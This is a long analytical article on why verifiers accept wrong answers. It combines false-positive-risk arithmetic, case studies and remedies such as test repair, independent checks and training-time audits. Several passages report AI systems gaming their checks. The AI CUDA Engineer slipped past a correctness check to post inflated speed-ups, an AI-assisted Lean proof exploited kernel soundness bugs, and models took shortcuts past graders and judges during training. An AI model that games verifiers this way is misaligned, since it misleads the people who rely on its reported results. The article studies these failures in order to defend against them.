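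### Twyman's law and false positive risk

Twyman's law, named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman, is the rule of thumb that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Ron Kohavi, who led work on online experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, popularised it among people who test changes to websites. These testers show the old version of a site to some visitors and the new version to others, then compare what the two groups do.

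Kohavi also drew attention to the false positive risk, which is the chance that a statistically significant improvement isn't real and is the same quantity as the wrong share. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022), he, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer calculate it for companies with different success rates. About 8% of the Airbnb search team's experiments succeeded, which gives a risk of 26.4%.

The calculation uses common settings for such tests. Of 1,000 new ideas, 80 work, and the test detects 64 (80%) of those. The other 920 don't work, but 23 (2.5%) of them look like significant improvements by chance. The risk that a significant improvement is false is therefore 23 out of 87, or about 26%. Many people would guess 5%, because they mistake the 5% significance threshold for the chance that a significant result is false.

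Repeating the test guards well against this kind of error. A useless idea has only a 2.5% chance of appearing to succeed again, compared with 80% for an idea that works, so two successes lower the risk that the idea is useless to about 1%. But repetition does little against a systematic error. If the software counts some purchases twice for visitors who see the new version, it will probably do so in the second test too.

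The odds formula accounts for both how often ideas work, which affects the false positive risk, and how large or strange a result is, which is the subject of Twyman's law. It also shows that the law's "usually wrong" holds only where honest results of that size are rarer than false ones. In code that nobody has tried to optimize, perhaps one attempt in 50 gives an honest hundredfold speed-up. If the chance of an exploit is still 1 in 1,000, the odds are 20 to 1 that such a speed-up is real.

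### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write programs for Nvidia's graphics processors and an evolutionary search to improve them. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Engineers had already tuned many of those operations for years, so real gains of that size should have been rare.

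Outside users soon reran some of the programs and couldn't reproduce the gains. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a loophole in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and withdrew the claims.

If programs are scored only on speed, one can score better by leaving out necessary work, so the evaluation depended on the correctness check to exclude programs that did this. Some programs could avoid that check, which meant they could outscore any that did the necessary work. This loophole made the large reported speed-ups the most doubtful, though it didn't prove that every speed-up was false.

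### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Formal proof seemed the safest setting. Stroebl and colleagues, for example, treat proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong proof. In Lean, a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every proof, so users have to trust the kernel but not the person or machine that wrote the proof.

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one rule is applied repeatedly. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and extensive computer searches have found no exception.

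On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained none of the gaps that Lean users mark with "sorry", and Lean reported that it relied on no unproved assumptions. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did Nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that Lean uses for a contradiction. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of his report. The release note for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, is dated the same day, 28 July (Lean, 2026).

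In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can accept a proof of any statement. Brossard's (2026) security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, demonstrated this with a proof that 0 = 1. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture that uses the bug passes whether or not the conjecture is true, so its acceptance is no evidence about the conjecture.

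Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem on 1 August, and a forum user, skybrian, posted long extracts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the postmortem, the disproof needed two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but a different bug made it accept the particular error there.

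The Nanoda bug was reported by Jeremy Chen and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's disproof passed a week-old version of Nanoda, and an up-to-date version would presumably have rejected it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only recently become available.

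Brossard concluded that rechecking a proof independently was not enough against this flaw. According to the postmortem, however, an independent kernel still helps because the exploit needed a separate bug in each program, but users need current versions of both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the bug in Lean's kernel because its developers had adapted the relevant part from Lean's code.

### Why success on ordinary proofs said little

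People have used Lean to check an enormous number of proofs, and the kernel's α on ordinary mistakes was presumably very low. But that α applies only to ordinary sources, which almost never produce a proof like this one.

Ordinary proofs pass through Lean's front end, which translates what a user writes into the form the kernel checks and would have caught the error. The bug was reachable only through metaprogramming, in which a user's code constructs a definition and passes it straight to the kernel. Someone could therefore have tested the kernel on millions of ordinary wrong proofs without triggering the bug, while a source that had learned how to trigger it could do so every time.

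The choice of α can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one project in a million could honestly disprove the conjecture, and the kernel accepts one in a billion ordinary wrong proofs. Setting α to one in a billion gives odds of 1,000 : 1 in favour of the disproof. But if one AI-assisted project in 10,000 finds and uses a bug in the kernel, α should be one in 10,000, and the odds are 100 : 1 against the disproof.

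The first calculation is wrong even with Nanoda as a second checker, because the disproof contained an error that the old version of Nanoda accepted, in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check. For proofs built this way, the chance of passing both checkers was close to 1. If the checkers' errors had been independent and each had accepted one in a billion wrong proofs, both would have accepted only one in a billion billion.

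### More bugs in proof checkers

Six days before Lean 4.32.2, the developers had released another version to fix a different soundness bug, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. According to Lean's release note, Patrick Hulin discovered it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the Collatz bug, it didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

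Lean's release note of 10 August lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five could also affect users of comparator. A later Lean note describes a memory fault that someone could have extended into a proof of False on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Nanoda wasn't vulnerable because it doesn't use the same underlying software.

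Other proof assistants have similar problems. In 2026, researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

De Moura expects more such cases. Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The discoveries support this claim about ability, but they don't show how often an AI system would exploit such a bug when asked only for a proof. Each fix also removes one route to a false proof for users who install it.

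A false proof can pass without a faulty kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's compiled code for one text operation gave a different answer from the operation's logical definition, which was enough to produce a contradiction.

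The trick is easy to detect because Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list for this proof includes an extra assumption that the compiled code is right. The same check would have missed the Collatz disproof, for which Lean listed no extra assumptions. A check that catches most exploits can therefore miss every exploit of one kind.

The length of a proof is also evidence. Trail of Bits contrasts its short proof with a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced. Sweeney (2025) started a discussion of an earlier claim, *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, in which Michael Rothgang immediately doubted the proof because it had only 140 lines. A legitimate proof that settles such a problem is very unlikely to be so short, whereas a proof that exploits a contradiction can be short whatever it claims to prove. However, a correct counterexample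 can also be short.

### A counterexample that held up

Six days before Kumar published his disproof, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5, a language model the company had released the month before.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that if the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number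 everywhere can always be reversed everywhere by a single polynomial map.

There were good reasons for doubt. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* recounts that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner had both claimed proofs of the conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors. Now a brief social media post claimed the opposite, and it came from an employee of the company that makes the model. But the post contained a formula that anyone could test. It turns the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three new ones:

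*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of them, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. This gives:

- *f*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- *f*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
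- *f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The other two points take no more work. The map sends all three points to the same point, so it has no inverse, since an inverse could return only one of them.

The other half of the claim is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. A computer algebra program can confirm this by multiplying out the determinant and checking that every term except −2 cancels. Testing random points is also a strong check. If the determinant weren't always −2, its difference from −2 would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 14. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a tester who picks each coordinate at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000,000 would then get exactly −2 with a probability of at most 14 in a million.

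Suppose a reader starts with odds of a million to one that the formula is wrong. If the determinant is −2 at one random point, the odds that the formula is wrong fall to at most 14 : 1. If it is −2 at a second, the odds are at least 5,000 : 1 that the formula is right. The tester has to pick the points at random after seeing the formula and use exact arithmetic. Any wrong formula then has at most a 14 in a million chance of passing at each point, however it was produced. The interactive proof with secret coin tosses gives the same kind of guarantee, but Lean's record on ordinary proofs does not.

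Mathematicians quickly confirmed the result by other means. A day or two after the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which proves in Isabelle that the determinant is always −2, that the three points have the same image, and that the map leads to counterexamples in every higher dimension. They used AI to help write the proofs. A Lean verification had appeared on the same day as the announcement they cite, before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. But the result doesn't depend on either proof checker, because people can do the calculation themselves.

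Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to understand how someone could have found the example without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he builds one with elementary algebra, starting with a third component that factors into simpler polynomials, which can't happen in a map with a polynomial inverse. He then solves for two other components that make the determinant constant, choosing the simplest option at each stage. The result is Alpöge's map in different coordinates. Van den Essen had already seen Alpöge's map, so his derivation doesn't show that the search was easy, but it confirms the counterexample by another route.

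Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, later described David Speyer's explanation of why the map behaves as it does. The explanation starts from the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangent lines can pass through one point, just as two tangents to a parabola meet at a point outside it, so a map that follows these lines can send different inputs to the same point. A change of coordinates then makes the determinant constant. Gao uses a generalization of this idea to construct further examples in four and five dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

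### Capability raises both terms

The two claims, both involving AI, appeared within a week of each other in July 2026. A reader who trusted formal verification would have believed the Collatz disproof, and one who dismissed every AI solution to a famous problem would have missed the Jacobian counterexample.

A more capable model can do more honest work, which raises the second term of the odds, but the same abilities also help it find weaknesses in a verifier, which raises the first. In the experiments with trains, for example, higher reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to solve more of the hard tasks and also to take more shortcuts on them.

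Whether a surprising result becomes more or less credible depends on which term grows faster. The table extends the hundredfold speed-up example to two possible successors to the original model.

| Model | Chance by exploit | Chance by honest work | Odds, exploit : honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 : 1 |
| Successor that improves more at honest work | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 : 1 |
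| Successor that improves more at exploits | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 : 1 |

Both successors produce reports of hundredfold speed-ups far more often than the original does. A user therefore can't tell from the number of such reports which kind of model produced them, and odds of an exploit estimated from experience with an older model are outdated.

The odds also depend on the task and the verifier. The same model may be much better at finding counterexamples than at writing long proofs, and a bug it can exploit in one checker may not exist in another. A surprising result is less likely to be an exploit when developers have fixed bugs in the verifier or when the field has many easy improvements left.

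A check can be worthwhile even when a result is probably an exploit. Suppose a conclusive check takes one day of work, and a genuine hundredfold speed-up would save 100 days. The check is then worthwhile if the chance that the result is genuine exceeds 1%, which means the odds of an exploit are below 99 : 1. It is easily worthwhile for the successor that is better at honest work, not quite worthwhile for the original model, and not worth the time for the successor that is better at exploits.

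## What lowers the wrong share?

Among accepted answers, the ratio of wrong to right is (1 − *p*)/*p* × α/(1 − β). Raising the base rate *p* lowers this ratio, which is why better ranking of patches helped automated program repair. Cutting β from 0.1 to zero lowers it by only 10%. The ratio is proportional to α, so most remedies are meant to reduce α or keep it from rising.

### How low α must be

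Solving the formula for α gives the highest false acceptance rate that keeps the wrong share at or below a chosen level *d*:

α ≤ *d* *p*(1 − β) / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *p*))

The table uses β = 0.1.

| Base rate *p* | Highest α for a wrong share of 5% | Highest α for a wrong share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 990 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2,090 | 1 in 10,900 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 21,100 | 1 in 110,000 |

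When right answers are rare, α has to be smaller than *d* times *p*. With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.05, the limit is about 0.000047. To show with 95% confidence that a verifier meets this limit, a tester would have to run it on about 63,000 wrong answers without a single false acceptance, and the result would hold only for answers from the same source.

Sometimes even one false acceptance is too many, for example if the first program that passes goes straight into service. If each attempt has at most an α chance of a false acceptance, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one in *N* attempts is at most *N*α. Keeping α at or below *d*/*N* therefore keeps that chance at or below *d*. For 1,000 attempts and *d* = 0.05, α must be at most 0.00005. The attempts don't have to be independent, but a search that learns from earlier attempts can raise the chance of a false acceptance on later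 ones above α.

The two limits are close because, with *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, it takes 1,111 attempts on average to get an accepted right answer, and 0.05/1,111 is 0.000045.

### Grinding in cryptography

Cryptographers also have to allow for repeated attempts. If a prover with a false claim has a one in a million chance of correctly answering an interactive verifier's random challenges, it will almost certainly fail on a single try.

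The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction from proofs whose challenges don't have to be secret. The prover computes each challenge by applying a hash function, a fixed procedure whose output looks random, to the claim and the messages so far. Anyone can then recompute the challenges and check the proof.

But the prover can now retry in private. If the hash function gives a challenge that the prover can't answer, the prover changes its opening message and computes a new challenge. Cryptographers call this grinding. It multiplies the soundness error by roughly the number of tries. With an error of one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million tries succeeds, and a computer may finish them in seconds. Designers therefore choose a far smaller error, such as 2⁻¹²⁸, so that even 2⁸⁰ tries give the prover only a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of success, or about one in 280 trillion.

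Grinding is much easier if the prover can work on one round at a time. Suppose a proof has 20 rounds, and a false claim survives each with probability 1/2. In an interactive proof, the chance of surviving all 20 is about one in a million. With hashed challenges, the prover can redo one round until it gets a challenge it can answer, then move on to the next. This takes about two tries per round, or 40 in total. Software tests that report which case failed can help a search in a similar way, because the search can keep the parts that pass and change the rest.

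If a verifier draws fresh random tests after it receives an answer, people cannot retry privately. The verifier can also limit the number of submissions. For example, when formulas for the Jacobian determinant are tested at one random point, the chance that any of 1,000 wrong formulas passes is at most 1.4%, however cleverly people search.

### Trading false rejections for soundness

A stricter verifier usually also rejects more right answers. Halving α halves the ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases both that ratio and the average number of attempts by 12.5% (0.9/0.8 = 1.125). A change that does both still lowers the ratio by 44%.

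The table shows how far this trade can go when *p* = 0.01.

| α | β | Average attempts per accepted right answer | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 111 | 52% |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 125 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 200 | 17% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2,000 | 66% |

The verifier in the fourth row rejects nine out of ten right answers, yet its accepted answers are the most reliable. The verifier in the last row accepts a tenth as many wrong answers as the one in the first row, but it rejects so many right answers that its wrong share is higher. An extra check lowers the wrong share if, among the answers accepted so far, it rejects a larger fraction of the wrong ones than of the right ones.

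### Repairing the tests

An added test can easily reject every patch. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks whose original tests had accepted wrong patches. Each new test was meant to pass on the correct patch and fail on a particular wrong one. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct patch, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. The faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the documented behaviour. Adding such a test can raise β to 1, leaving the task with no valid solution.

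Running every new test on the correct patch and discarding the ones that fail is a safeguard that takes little work. But it doesn't catch tests that are too narrow and reject other correct solutions, like many of those in OpenAI's audit, and it doesn't show whether a test rejects the wrong patch. Rajan initially had a language-model judge decide whether it did, then ran the tests to check the judge's verdicts. In the 61 cases where the judge had approved a test and running it gave a clear answer, only 31 tests passed on the correct patch and failed on the wrong one. Another 14 failed on the correct patch, and 16 passed on both.

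In the run without the safeguard, the judge's verdicts implied that 7 of 8 tasks had been repaired, but the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's newer results don't support an earlier claim, cited by Gupta and Joshi, that 9 of 11 tasks were repaired.

Repairs worked much better when a test counted only if it passed the correct patch and failed the wrong one. Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. But each of these tests is known to reject only one wrong patch. Repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2 took 404 engineer-hours, and single-attempt attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks in the new version.

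Repair can nevertheless make attacks much harder. Rajan cites a project in which AI agents alternately attacked and repaired the graders of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5's success rate against the graders fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. Starting with the worst tests also helps. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's MBPP experiment removes about half of the rewarded false acceptances.

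Attacks don't expose every weakness in a grader. Rajan also corrupted correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the 780 results through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, though none of the earlier attacks had succeeded on those tasks.

### Several checks at once

If an answer has to pass several checks whose errors are independent, the checks' false acceptance rates multiply. Two checks with α = 0.05 together accept only 0.25% of wrong answers. Their acceptance rates for right answers multiply too, so if each has a false rejection rate of β = 0.1, the pair rejects 19% of right answers.

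Repeating the same check helps only against random errors. Program A passes the three sorting tests however often they run.

Different checks can also share weaknesses. In the table, each check again has α = 0.05. The last column assumes that 1% of wrong answers are certain to pass every check and that errors on the other 99% are independent.

| Checks passed | α with independent errors | α with a shared 1% |
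|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0003% |

With the shared weakness, a third or fourth check contributes almost nothing.

Language-model judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

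*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

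Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation. Some of the disagreement with the human majority may reflect ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found a similar figure, 1.99 votes, on a benchmark that asks which of two responses is better and has a fixed answer key. These experiments didn't cover code or proofs, where a test suite and a language model that reads the program may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

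Checks whose errors are uncorrelated on ordinary answers may still fail together on answers found by a search. Suppose each of two checks accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, and both accept the same wrong answer one time in a million, as independence predicts. If those joint failures have a common trigger, training that rewards passing both checks can make the trigger more common, and the pair's α can rise from one in a million towards 1. The false Collatz disproof similarly passed two proof checkers through a different bug in each.

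### Checks kept out of selection

Developers can protect a check by not using its verdicts to choose or train anything. Suppose a process selects answers with one verifier and runs a separate check only at the end. Selection makes answers that fool the verifier more common, but it doesn't favour those that also fool the check. If the two make unrelated errors, the check's α stays the same.

The protection ends when a rejection leads to another try. If the held-back check has an α of 0.05 and a developer replaces each rejected result with a new one, ten wrong results give a 40% chance of at least one false acceptance, and 50 give a 92% chance. This is resampling, even if a person does it over several months. Choosing the best of 20 trained models by their scores on a held-back test has a similar effect. A model trained directly on the check's verdicts can learn to exploit the check, which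 can greatly raise α.

Held-back checks can still measure the wrong share. For example, if an accurate check finds no errors in a random sample of 300 accepted answers, the wrong share is below 1% with 95% confidence. After developers use the results to change the system, they need a new check, or at least new test cases, for the next measurement.

A held-back check isn't safe if it has the same weaknesses as the verifier that guides training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained with reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the judge the researchers used as their standard. The models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

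The survey also covers an attempt to harden judges against exploits. Researchers fine-tuned each judge on text that had fooled it, then used it to train another model. The average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses seen before hardening. But when the researchers searched for new text that could fool the hardened judges, they found examples that made them accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

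*The Verification Horizon*, which studies four kinds of reward for coding agents, concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable, so verifiers must develop along with them. That conclusion is plausible for test suites and judges, which capture only part of what a user wants. But it is too strong as a general rule, because a verifier with a worst-case guarantee for an exactly defined task doesn't need to change when the model improves.

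### Correcting for known error rates

Training algorithms can also compensate for a verifier's errors. Cai and colleagues developed two corrections for random errors. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

(*r* − α) / (1 − α − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

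The denominator is Youden's index *J*, so when *J* is small, a single wrong verdict has a large effect. At *J* = 0.1, the rewards for acceptance and rejection are ten points apart.

The forward correction avoids this division and needs only β. It gives an accepted answer a weight of β and a rejected one a weight of β − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training pushes the model away from wrong answers, which makes right ones more likely.

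Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each reward with the rest of its group, which removes any fixed shift or rescaling. This comparison would cancel the backward correction if the correction came first, so both corrections have to be applied afterward.

Cai and colleagues estimate β during training by sending a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, a small verifier. If the checker accepts 900 answers and TinyV overturns 10 rejections in a 10% sample, there are probably about 100 false rejections in total, so β is roughly 100/1,000, or 0.1. This calculation treats every accepted answer as right, which is reasonable only if the checker has very few false acceptances.

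The researchers first tested the corrections with artificial random errors. They then set β to 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others, while keeping α at 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. It averaged 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

The fall without a correction is surprising because *J* was positive for both groups of formats, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts progress in that case. The equation assumes the same error rates for all right answers, so rejections that depend on format may explain part of the difference between the prediction and the result. The large gain may also depend on something else in the training setup that made the uncorrected run unusually bad.

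Gains with a real rule-based checker were smaller. For four models, the forward correction raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with the checker alone. Using TinyV only to overturn the checker's rejections gave a lower score than the checker alone for three of the four models, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

Neither correction can identify an exploit. In the example with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an exploit that always passes gets 1.29 under the backward correction, while right answers average 1. Under the forward correction, it gets 0.2, while right answers average 0. The exploit keeps its advantage because it passes more often than right answers.

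Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on another kind of systematic error, in which the wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes. It failed even when given the true error rates. According to the survey, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false acceptance.

### Audits during training

Correcting for exploits requires information that the verifier doesn't provide. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases. Suppose a verifier always accepts two kinds of output, X and Y. In the first case, X is right and Y is an exploit, and in the second, X is the exploit and Y is right. The verdicts, rewards and changes to the model are identical in both cases. A method that uses only this record must treat each output the same way in both, so if it suppresses the exploit in one case, it suppresses the right answer in the other. The proof doesn't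 apply to someone who also knows what the task requires.

Their solution, projected audit correction, uses audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are right. It adds an adjustment to each training step:

1. Estimate the direction *g* in which changing the model's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. Use the audits to estimate the direction *h* that increases exploits fastest.
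3. Remove the part of *h* that lies along *g*, which leaves *h* − (*g*·*h*/‖*g*‖²)*g*.
4. Move the parameters in the opposite direction to the remainder.

For example, if *g* is (1, 0) and *h* is (0.6, 0.8), the remainder is (0, 0.8). A small move against the remainder reduces exploits without changing the acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every right answer, the accepted outputs are all either right answers or exploits, so having fewer exploits means having more right answers. This may not hold if the verifier also rejects some right answers.

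Moya and colleagues tested the method on the task in which Qwen2-0.5B replaces digits and can pass by copying a wrong hint. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs, with and without the projection in step 3.

| Share of accepted answers audited | Right, with projection | Exploits, with projection | Right, without projection | Exploits, without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
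| All | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Half | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Before this training, 30.5% of the answers were right and 39.1% were exploits. After training without audits, only 2.2% were right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was almost as effective as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run on average instead of 293.

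The projection sped up learning but didn't improve the final result, so most of the benefit came from the correctness labels. With every accepted answer audited, the model reached 85.0% correct after five rounds with the projection and 65.6% without it.

This is direct evidence that audits can reverse the spread of an exploit, but the conditions were favourable. The model was small, the task was artificial, the verifier made no false rejections, and the exploit was already common at the start. Random audits are much less likely to find a rare exploit. If 1% of accepted answers were exploits, 72 audits would have about a 52% chance of including at least one. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 7%.

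Using a perfect verifier occasionally has worked less well against another planted exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier at every second training step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Using it every tenth step was enough only for the milder faults, where it made a permanent plateau temporary.

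The audit labels in Moya and colleagues' experiment were exact. In practice, people or language models might have to supply them, and both make mistakes. Since audits steer training, a model could learn to produce wrong answers that pass the audits too.
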